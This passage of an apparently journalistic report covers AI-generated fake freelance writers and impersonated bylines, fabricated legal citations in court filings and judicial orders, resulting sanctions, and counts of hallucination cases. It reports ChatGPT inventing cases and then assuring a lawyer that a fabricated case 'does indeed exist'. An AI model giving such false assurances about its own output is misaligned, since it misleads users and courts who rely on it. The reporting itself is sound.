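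Hune-Brown arranged a video call, which Goldiee changed to a voice call ten minutes beforehand. She was cheerful and quick, gave her Toronto address as "Bloor", a long commercial street, and said that her personal assistant had interviewed Martin. When he mentioned that he had written to the Scottish professor, she hung up. The call went badly for her because he had spent two weeks checking and knew what to ask. An unprepared editor would have heard a friendly young woman describing her own pitch.

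The publications removed her articles as he contacted them. Outrider, the non-profit that ran the climate story, left an error page and no explanation. Dwell announced a retraction, saying an investigation had found the article below its standards. The Guardian's notice at first read only "removed pending review", which was much vaguer than King's apology.

These differences affected other editors. The lifestyle site PS had earlier removed two of Goldiee's stories, with a note about "editorial standards". Its former editor, who remembered the stories as borrowing too heavily from other publications, told Hune-Brown he was the third editor in a couple of months to write and ask about her. Each had to ask privately because the note didn't explain the removal. After Hune-Brown's article appeared, an American editor midway through one of Goldiee's drafts searched her name again and found it,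 The Local reported a week later. A small newsroom on the West Coast had assigned her a story that same week.

Goldiee's use of AI remains an inference, and some of her work was sound. A publicist confirmed that she had interviewed the actor Nico Santos for Vogue Philippines. Hune-Brown came to believe that she is one real person, probably from Nigeria or living there, for whom an American magazine's fee would be a lot of money.

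### An invoice in another name

On 7 April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press published a column containing almost nothing a suspicious reader could check. Its supposed author, Joseph Wales, described nine years of gig work in rural West Virginia, two daughters who had to wait for ice cream when a client paid late, and front porches he remembered from the Mississippi Delta. He wondered whether anyone at the other end of the screen knew he was a person. He quoted no interviews and attributed his facts to "different studies" and unnamed researchers.

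Kevin Edwards, who edits the opinion section, explained in the Mississippi Free Press that he noticed nothing odd until Wales sent an invoice in a different name. Even then, he doubted the author but not the column. After finding that the social media links were dead, he searched for the name alongside a company from the résumé and found another editor who had realized the same writer was fake before publishing anything. Edwards then reviewed other recent submissions from new contributors, found a batch of AI-generated columns under different names, and pulled three that he had planned to run.

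He replaced the column with an editor's note and published an account that called the mistake his own. Plagiarism Today's *Mississippi Publication Accidentally Publishes AI Article* (2026) dates that account to the week of 20 April, so the error lasted about two weeks, about as long as the one at Wired. In both cases, the accounting process and the discovery came after publication.

### A real journalist's name

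On 19 June 2026, the news section of Science, the American research journal, published an article on how the heartbeat affects the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established science journalist in Britain. Williams had not written it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026), somebody had claimed her name and past articles as their own, and had dealt with both the editors and the scientists quoted only by email.

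*A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked* (Cutts, 2026) reconstructs the events from Williams's public posts. On 24 August the impostor pitched a story to the rival journal Nature. Two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, needed several rounds of email to decide that something was wrong. Nature's Brendan Maher then told Williams, who posted warnings on LinkedIn with screenshots of the messages. An editor at Science saw the warnings, and on 16 September, 89 days after publication, the journal replaced the article with a statement about the impersonation.

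Science might have exposed the fraud in June by writing to Williams at an address it found independently. A payment check did not expose it, because Science paid the impostor. Looking up the writer's earlier work would not have exposed it either, because Williams was a real person who had written that work.

The byline was false. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the article itself was accurate, although Cutts notes that two of its quotations came from other writers' stories. The evidence of AI use comes from Pangram, an AI detector. Analysis after the discovery indicated heavy AI use in the pitch and first draft, and one of the impostor's emails scored 100% when Cutts tested it. She does not consider this evidence conclusive.

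### Daniel Robson and the value of a previous byline

In September 2026 the Canadian magazine Policy Options removed an article credited to Daniel Robson because it could not resolve concerns about his identity (Policy Options, 2026). Several other Canadian sites also took down his work and told readers that they could not verify who he was and that AI had probably generated the persona, according to *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona* (Kestler-D'Amours, 2026).

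Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026) takes credit for exposing Robson, though Policy Options had posted its explanation at least five days before the article appeared. Türkiye Today reports that Robson worked by email and rarely telephoned. If he was targeting Moroccan dissidents, as the article alleges, his motive was political, and a check based on payment would be a poor way to catch him.

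An editor who looked Robson up would have found his columns at other Canadian outlets, as they would for a real columnist. Each outlet that published him therefore made him more believable to the next. If every editor relies on the one before, nobody may have checked that a writer is real, even when several bylines make it look as though several editors checked independently.

Blanchard's pitches show how earlier bylines can make a writer more believable. In a comment under Press Gazette's story, an editor who gave his name as Mike said she had once pitched to him and had sent two scholarly papers when he asked for samples. He noticed another surname at the top of the pages and found that she had pasted her name over the real authors' names. He thought he had been lucky, because he might have believed her if he had seen her bylines in well-known publications. By August she could send Furedi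 a link to her SFGate article.

An identity check protects readers only if the publisher cares about the result. These publishers all wanted human writers, but others may not. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) describes a site called We News. When the agency tried to contact the site's prolific "Quebec correspondent" and other reporters and editors, it received error messages.

### Experts who answer journalists' requests

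A real reporter can also quote an invented expert in good faith. Services such as Qwoted and ResponseSource let journalists post a question and receive answers from people who offer expertise. A journalist on deadline can get a quotation by email without speaking to anyone.

"Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within months. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no sign of her practice and judged her portrait and much of her output to be AI-generated. Forbes used her advice on home offices, and she also appeared in Glamour, Vice and the parenting site Netmums. Her profiles all led back to Davincified, a website selling paint-by-numbers kits, where she was "expert in residence". She did not answer requests to verify her identity, and Qwoted removed her after her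 details proved false.

The likely reward is publicity. An earlier Press Gazette investigation, which Tobitt summarises, found people giving AI-written answers under possibly fake names so that news sites would mention a brand and sometimes link to it, which helps the brand in search results. Waugh's evidence does not establish who created Nicolaou. She was hard to catch because advice on the benefits of sunlight or on low-effort self-care can be sensible whoever wrote it. The claim that a qualified therapist gave the advice is false. A journalist could test that claim by checking a professional register or the supposed clinic, but not from the quotation alone.

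### What the checks catch, and what they cost

Payment details are the easiest identity check because publishers need them anyway. Wired and the Mississippi Free Press would have been warned in time if they had asked for them before publication. The check can also flag honest freelancers, who may invoice through a company, write under a maiden name or live in a country where the publisher's payment system works badly, so editors should ask about a mismatch rather than reject the writer for it.

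Asking specific questions about the reporting takes almost as little effort, and an honest writer can usually answer them. Furedi, for example, asked for the public records. An editor at another magazine, who spoke to Tobitt anonymously, turned Blanchard down and made up a person she might interview to show what was missing. Blanchard replied that she would interview that person.

Editors can test whether a writer knows the material by talking to them live. Tom Zeller Jr., who edits the science magazine Undark and wrote the Columbia Journalism Review article, received an elaborate pitch about the US military's recruitment of men with low IQ scores for the Vietnam War. The writer avoided a video meeting but eventually agreed to talk. She turned out to be a young woman, possibly a child, who said she was in Pakistan. She did not know what was in her pitch. She had already placed stories elsewhere.

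A video call is weaker proof of identity than it seems. The Markup (2026), a technology news site, interviewed a job applicant who said, in answer to an unscripted question, that he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, and that it felt freezing there that day. It was 82 degrees Fahrenheit, which raised doubts about him. The interviewer later sent a screenshot to a publication that had supposedly employed him, and a contact there who knew the real person replied that this was not the man it had hired. A social scientist told Hune-Brown about research participants who switched off their cameras on Zoom and paused for a long time before each answer, presumably to consult ChatGPT.

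An in-person meeting would be harder to fake, but requiring one would shut out writers who live far away or can't afford to travel. The Mississippi Free Press has taken a step in that direction by recruiting more freelancers through local networks. This makes it easier to confirm who new writers are, but harder for people outside those networks to write for the newspaper.

Contacting the people quoted is the only one of these checks that tests the article itself. It takes little effort from the writer but can take the editor weeks, as it did when Hune-Brown checked one freelancer. It cannot help with a first-person essay like Wales's. It might also have cleared the impostor who used Caroline Williams's name, because that person did email scientists for quotations, although one scientist who knew the real Williams found the message's tone confusing. Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor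 who rejected Blanchard, began asking writers for identification from their interviewees. That would catch invented people, but a whistleblower or a patient may refuse to provide it.

Editors have good reason to doubt AI detectors for this purpose. Two of them cleared Blanchard's Wired story, and Kevin Edwards considers them unreliable. Pangram flagged the Science impostor's text, but only after the journal knew about the fraud. Even a correct result doesn't show who sent an email. Undark makes contributors tick a box to confirm they have read its ban on AI-generated text, but Zeller writes that this step has made no difference.

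The number of AI pitches makes checking them harder. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* quotes a desk head at a British tabloid who receives "a blizzard" of them. The Grind, a Toronto publication, had to postpone an issue after it tried some new writers and attracted many scammers. Hune-Brown used to answer every thoughtful pitch, but after the Goldiee investigation he could not face searching the pitches left in his inbox for real ones.

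New writers bear much of this burden. Maher told Columbia Journalism Review that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him. Carmine Starnino, editor-in-chief of The Walrus, told Hune-Brown that his magazine was "inching toward more seasoned writers" whose voices readers already know. This is understandable, but a writer's reputation helps an editor only if that writer is the person sending the emails. The impostor at Science got in by using an established writer's name.

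## Invented citations in lawyers' filings

A court knows who filed a brief, whereas an editor may never find out who sent in an article. Lawyers also need a licence to practise. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule also applies to people who represent themselves.

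Legal citations are easy to check. The citation "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" should lead to a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. In 2023 ChatGPT gave that citation for a case called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but it leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a different case from a different court, as Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) noted in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

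Opposing lawyers also have a reason to check citations, because an argument loses most of its force if its precedents don't exist. If they report a problem, the judge can demand an explanation and punish the lawyer responsible if it is inadequate. But the reader who asked a New York Times reporter where the Poilievre quotation came from had no way to make anyone answer.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022 because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period, and they needed cases to support this.

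Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in New York's state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He therefore tried ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, and its answer cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases it cited.

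Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they had "been unable to locate most of the case law" and that the few real cases did not support Mata's points. They listed seven decisions they could not find. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. He later testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

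The court also searched for the cited cases without success. On 11 April Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions, and the next day he added a ninth. He warned that he would dismiss the case if LoDuca did not comply. LoDuca got an extra week by claiming to be on vacation, but it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca filed copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions, including six that ChatGPT had written.

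The invented opinions look convincing at first. "Varghese" names three real federal judges and has a docket number that belongs to another case. It begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and breaks off without a conclusion. Another, "Petersen", cites itself as precedent. Castel described the legal analysis in "Varghese" as "gibberish", and the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the court had never issued the opinion.

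Castel issued a show-cause order on 4 May. On 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's lawyers had reported that they could not find the cases, Schwartz admitted that they came from ChatGPT. He had asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". That answer could not verify the case, because ChatGPT could invent a confirmation too.

On 22 June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion, enclosing the opinion. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and much of his reasoning concerned what they did after the first warning. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April. None of the lawyers ever asked to withdraw the original filing. Castel did not award Avianca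 legal fees because it had not asked for them.

The lawyers hired to defend Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in their own brief, then noticed and corrected the mistake.

### From a failed search to a sanction

In 2023, Judge Castel called a court filing with invented citations unprecedented. Three years later, US federal judges deal with such filings often enough to follow a familiar sequence of steps.

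People first suspect that a citation is invented when they look up the case and cannot find it. The lawyer may instead have mistyped a number or cited a decision that only some databases carry, so judges usually ask for a copy of the decision before they accuse anyone.

An opponent who discovers invented citations can mention them in their next brief, as Avianca's lawyers did, or file a formal motion for sanctions. Under Rule 11, a formal motion gives the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing and avoid sanctions. This grace period does not apply when the judge raises the matter, but in New York's federal courts the judge must then find that the lawyer acted in bad faith, which is harder to establish than carelessness. Federal courts in Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas apply an objective test under Rule 11, so a lawyer there can break the rule while honestly believing that the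 cases exist.

The judge then issues a show-cause order, identifying the suspect material and setting a date for an explanation. The explanation strongly affects the penalty. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. She had used AI to draft most or all of a brief without checking it, and the judges found that she had not been forthcoming when they asked about it. They said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more candid. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opposing lawyer found six nonexistent cases in an opening brief. The lawyer responsible called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases while doing so. The appeal papers cited 23 fake cases in total.

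Rule 11 limits the penalty to what will deter the lawyer and others from doing the same. The options include a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine, payment of the opponent's costs and referral to the authorities that license lawyers.

The judge must also decide whether to strike the defective filing or disregard part of it. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court removed two fictitious citations from a criminal appeal brief, along with the arguments that depended on them, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). When a court does this, the client loses an argument because of the lawyer's mistake. Many lawyers ask to file a corrected version, but the judge can refuse it, and corrected versions sometimes contain errors too.

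### Fake cases on both sides

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, claimed that the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, owed him legal fees. In November 2025 the city asked the court to decide the case without a trial, and both sides filed briefs over the following weeks. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find some of the cases they cited. On 10 December she issued the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). It listed four suspect cases in the city's briefs and two in Withers's, and required the lawyers to bring two copies of each to court.

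None of the four lawyers knew about the fakes in their own briefs until that order arrived, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order*, which Aycock signed on 8 June 2026. Neither side had reported the other's fakes either, and lawyers who don't look up their own citations are unlikely to look up their opponents'. The fake cases in *Mata* were exposed because the opponent had an interest in checking, but that didn't happen here.

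Two of the lawyers had drafted the filings. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, had used a program called First Drafts and told Aycock she had not known that AI could invent cases. Aycock did not believe her because so many such incidents were already public. In March 2026, two months after apologizing at the hearing, Wilson filed papers that cited nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April.

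Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, had used research software that, by her first account, did not cover Mississippi. She was a partner at a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the software's output. She stressed that her briefs had stated the law correctly even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, adopting an Alabama judge's view that it was a "stroke of pure luck". A lawyer who hasn't read the cases has no good way of knowing whether a brief states the law correctly, and a lighter penalty for guessing right would reward lawyers for not checking.

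The other two lawyers, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, did not use AI. Wilson and Williams were from out of state and needed a Mississippi lawyer to sponsor them and share responsibility for the case. Ridgeway discussed the drafts with Wilson but did not check the citations. McClinton let Williams add McClinton's signature to filings that McClinton had not read. As with LoDuca in 2023, a second signature made another person answerable without providing the second check it should have.

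Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined Williams $3,500, Wilson $2,500 and the two local lawyers $1,000 each. She also barred Wilson and Williams from her district for two years and sent her order to the bar associations of three states. The Mississippi Free Press reported in *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) that Wilson expected the Louisiana and Mississippi bar associations to review the matter and thought that was fair.

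Withers and the city had done nothing wrong, but they faced consequences too. Aycock had cancelled their March trial, and they now had 60 days to find new lawyers. She dismissed as moot both sides' requests to file corrected briefs, so seven months after the city made its request, the court still had no usable arguments on it.

### How penalties vary

The mildest outcome is criticism in a judgment. In a 2026 dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister in London's High Court relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, the judge hearing the case warned against using unchecked AI output.

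Fines for invented citations are often small. On 9 February 2026 the US appeals court for the Tenth Circuit fined Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer, $1,000. Amarsingh, who was suing Frontier Airlines over alleged racial bias against her, had admitted using AI to draft a brief that cited nonexistent cases. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the court also referred her to Maryland's disciplinary authorities. A referral can matter far more than the fine, since those authorities may be able to restrict or end a lawyer's right to practise.

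Paying the other side's fees usually costs lawyers more than a fine. On 13 March 2026 the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a set of lawsuits over an incident at a city fireworks show, to pay their opponents' fees and double costs, plus $15,000 each. The decision appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026). In a Florida case, fees alone came to more than $85,000, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Fee awards have a practical justification because the other side had to spend paid hours looking for cases that did not exist.

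A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay the opposing lawyers up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The Ninth Circuit went further on 3 June 2026 and suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that their briefs included nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations, which the lawyers defended as typos.

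Judge Terry Moorer of Alabama imposed about $55,000 in sanctions on a lawyer, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026), which published the decision in April. Moorer had already found problems in the lawyer's earlier filings. He referred the lawyer to the state bar and recommended that it find him "incompetent to practice law".

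A court can also dismiss the case. On 14 June 2023, a Maine court dismissed the case of a person without a lawyer who had cited two fabricated cases in a dispute with the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Dismissal is easier to justify when the litigant made the mistake than when a lawyer did, because it falls on the person responsible. Aycock warned Withers that she would dismiss his case too unless he found a new lawyer or told her that he would represent himself.

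The number of fake cases does not fully explain why these penalties differ. Repeat offenses and dishonesty explain some of the rest, but Aycock noted that courts in her circuit had no uniform framework for choosing a sanction, so the penalty also depends partly on the judge.

Judges have also begun to blame lawyers who fail to catch invented citations in their opponents' filings. A June 2026 ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026) reports that courts had admonished lawyers for this over the past year, and that in at least two cases judges refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had not pointed out the errors. This gives lawyers a second reason to check their opponents' citations, although it also makes them do the other side's checking without pay.

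### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known count of these cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by late November 2026. In October, about two-thirds of the cases were American, according to Vaquill (2026). Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to obtain there, so the proportion is weak evidence of which country's lawyers are more careless.

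Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database counts decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on false AI content. Each decision gets one entry, however many fakes were involved. The entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The database leaves out most bare allegations, as well as any fake that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not mention.

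Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers the American entries up to October 2025 and reports 160 cases involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers. Solo practices and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up 90% of the firms in the lawyers' cases. Pfefferkorn suggests heavy caseloads and a lack of support as reasons. Large firms may also have more people to catch fake citations before filing, so the figure may partly reflect differences in checking as well as in AI use.

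For *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published decisions for phrases that judges use when they cannot verify a case. He found at least 211 invented cases in 111 decisions between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026. Seven of the decisions came in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In 87 of the 111 decisions, people without lawyers had filed the fake cases. The count of 211 is a minimum because in 54 decisions the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them. Macintosh Zheng is developing a citation checker, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but anyone can repeat his search.

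British totals depend on what is counted. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, Bot Mutiny reports, but it counted undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools. In one of its cases, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a tear-jerking victim statement.

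Courts often infer the use of AI without proof. In 82 of the 111 Canadian decisions, the judge found or presumed that AI had produced the fake cases, and in the other 29 the source remained uncertain. Charlotin marks some entries as "implied", including one in which an Australian court said only that a man who cited fictitious authorities had perhaps had help from a program such as ChatGPT. The inference is often reasonable, because a realistic citation for a case that never existed is an odd mistake for a person to make unaided.

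A lawyer in a Nebraska appeal admitted that two of the cases she cited did not exist and could not explain how they got into her brief, but she denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section. The court did not decide whether anyone had. A tracker kept by Axis Intelligence recorded the case as an AI incident, even though its entry included her denial. Newsroom America reports that the site newswire.nz noticed the discrepancy.

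### More cases, more checking, or both

Charlotin's total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. Some of this growth must reflect wider use of AI, but more people were also looking for fakes, and Charlotin was getting better at finding the decisions. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains the rise, since it had not turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This objection is fair for Charlotin's searches, which can reach old decisions, but weaker for judges and lawyers, who check the briefs in front of them and have no reason to go back to a case that closed in 2023.

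The quarterly figures then began to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. The latest figures are provisional, however. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article of 23 November, but he had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the additions were therefore older decisions, and the third-quarter count may not yet be complete. Courts also issue decisions weeks or months after the filings, so any improvement in the tools takes time to show up in the figures.

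Charlotin himself concludes that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* roughly compares about 955 documented American cases with some 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the real number is almost certainly higher. The comparison also makes the problem look rarer than it is, because many lawsuits end without anyone writing a brief that cites precedents. A better denominator would be the number of briefs written with AI, which nobody knows.

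### Tools that retrieve real cases

Legal publishers sell AI research tools meant to prevent invented citations. These tools search a database of real court decisions for relevant passages. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, with links to the decisions. The model is less likely to invent a case because it has real ones to work from.

Errors can still occur in both the search and the model's account of what it finds. The search may return a case that uses the right words but concerns a different rule, or one that a higher court has since overturned. Even when the case is relevant and still valid, the model may misstate it. For example, judges usually summarize the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and a model can report that argument as the ruling. It can also leave out a condition the ruling depended on. Because the link opens a real decision, a hurried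 lawyer may assume the point has been checked.

A well-known 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found that legal AI tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Pfefferkorn notes that the study covered products from LexisNexis and Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the figures are best read as a record of how early legal tools performed, not of how often current versions fail.

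A newer test of general-purpose models, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, put the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 6.57% in legal filings and found no steady decline from one GPT model to the next. The newer models also produced more citations per document and cited less familiar cases, which take longer to check. These findings cast some doubt on Charlotin's explanation for the fall in cases, but GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and lawyers use many other products.

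Court records confirm that specialist legal tools don't prevent these mistakes, but the records can't be used to calculate an error rate. Records for 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases include the name of the tool the lawyer used. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. Some lawyers had used several tools, and a lawyer facing a penalty has an obvious reason to mention the most reputable one.

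A search engine can also mislead a lawyer who doesn't use a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in London. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. According to the report, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

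Misstatements of real cases may be replacing invented cases. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit remarked in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. In a Delaware case that November, *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee cited only real decisions, but the quotations were fake and he misstated the law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court fined him $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

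Misstated cases are much harder to catch than invented ones. Avianca's lawyers could show with a quick search that "Varghese" was missing, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that free tools can now do the same. A real case that a brief misstates still turns up in that search. An opponent without a lawyer may be unable to tell from the ruling that the brief is wrong, and a busy judge may rely on the brief.

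## Invented material in judges' own orders

In a Georgia divorce case, a judge signed an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have written the order. In many American state courts, the winning side drafts an order for the judge to sign, so a lawyer's unchecked citation can become part of the court's decision. The wife, Nimat Shahid, had asked the judge to reopen the divorce, arguing that she had never received proper notice of it. When she appealed and pointed out the fake cases, the husband's lawyer filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. On 30 June 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges suspected that AI had produced the fake citations, but nobody had admitted using it.

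In December 2024, the Bengaluru bench of India's Income Tax Appellate Tribunal ruled against Buckeye Trust in a tax dispute and cited several judgments that did not exist. The tribunal withdrew the order to rehear the case. Here too, AI use is only suspected.

Unlike a lawyer's brief, a court order is binding, and people who disobey it risk punishment for contempt. An order is also harder to challenge. Rule 11 covers lawyers and litigants but not judges, and a litigant cannot make a judge show cause. The losing side can ask the judge to correct or reconsider the order, or it can appeal, though in federal court an appeal may have to wait. A party can usually appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, which blocks an action until the case ends, but not a temporary restraining order, which blocks it for a few weeks until the judge can hold a hearing. A defendant usually can't immediately appeal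 a refusal to dismiss a lawsuit either. So the judge who issued a flawed order often decides alone, at first, what to do about it.

### Two orders withdrawn on the same day

Two federal judges had to make that decision in July 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, was handling an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, was handling *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a challenge to House Bill 1193, a new state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges.

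| Date | CorMedix (Judge Neals) | *Jackson Federation of Teachers* (Judge Wingate) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Neals issues his opinion | |
| 20 July | | Wingate issues a temporary restraining order |
| 22 July | Defence lawyers list errors in a letter | The state asks him to correct the order |
| 23 July | Neals withdraws the opinion | Wingate replaces the order |
| 28 July | | The state asks him to restore the original and explain the errors |
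| 1 August | | Wingate refuses, calling the errors "clerical" |
| August | | Wingate grants a preliminary injunction |
| 6 October | Senator Chuck Grassley asks about AI | Grassley asks about AI |
| 20–21 October | Neals discloses an intern's use of ChatGPT | Wingate discloses a law clerk's use of Perplexity |
| 22 October 2026 | | The Fifth Circuit vacates the injunction and orders a new judge |

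Neals had refused to dismiss the investors' lawsuit. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the defendants' lawyers found that his opinion misquoted the defendants, attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and said judges in other cases had refused to dismiss lawsuits that they had dismissed. The last error is especially damaging in an opinion about whether to dismiss a lawsuit, because it turns a precedent for one side into a precedent for the other. The decisions were real, so the lawyers had to read them to find the errors, and they sent their letter 22 days after the opinion.

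Wingate's order contained false statements about the lawsuit. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), it listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. It listed two state officials as defendants in roles in which they had not been sued. It attributed quotations to House Bill 1193 that are not in the law, such as "institutional bias". It also cited declarations (signed statements of evidence) from four people who did not appear anywhere in the case.

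The state's lawyers were able to object within two days because they knew who was suing them and could compare the quotations with the law they were defending. They also had a reason to object, having lost. The plaintiffs had won, so they had less reason to look for faults in the order, but they did not oppose the state's request for a correction.

To grant the restraining order, Wingate had to find that the plaintiffs were likely to suffer harm without it, and some of the false material concerned this point. The order said that three universities had already cancelled DEI programs because of the law. FindLaw points out that the plaintiffs had not alleged this or submitted any document to support it, and that such errors could affect the legal analysis.

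### A correction with a nonexistent case in it

Wingate posted the new version on 23 July, but it carried the date of the original. According to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, the filing stamp read 20 July, while the signature was dated 22 July. Someone who opened only the new document could have thought that Wingate had named the right plaintiffs from the start. The dating may have had an innocent reason, such as avoiding doubt about when the restraint began.

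Readers could see from the docket that the original had been replaced, but not what had been wrong with it. The original was no longer available there.

The new version also had a false citation. On 28 July, *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025), published by the news site Mississippi Today, reported that it still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. The reporters searched for the case and concluded that either it did not exist or the citation was wrong. Two days later, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) printed the full citation and noted that there seemed to be no case with that name or at that page. Anyone with access to a legal database, including Wingate's staff, could have done the same search in minutes.

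On 28 July, the day of the Mississippi Today report, the state asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket alongside the new version and to explain the errors. He refused on 1 August, writing that "no further explanation is warranted". According to the ABA Journal, he said that neither side had asked him to cancel or change the restraining order, and that Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court correct "clerical mistakes" and errors arising from oversight or omission. He added that Fifth Circuit precedent allows such corrections if they do not change the substance of a ruling.

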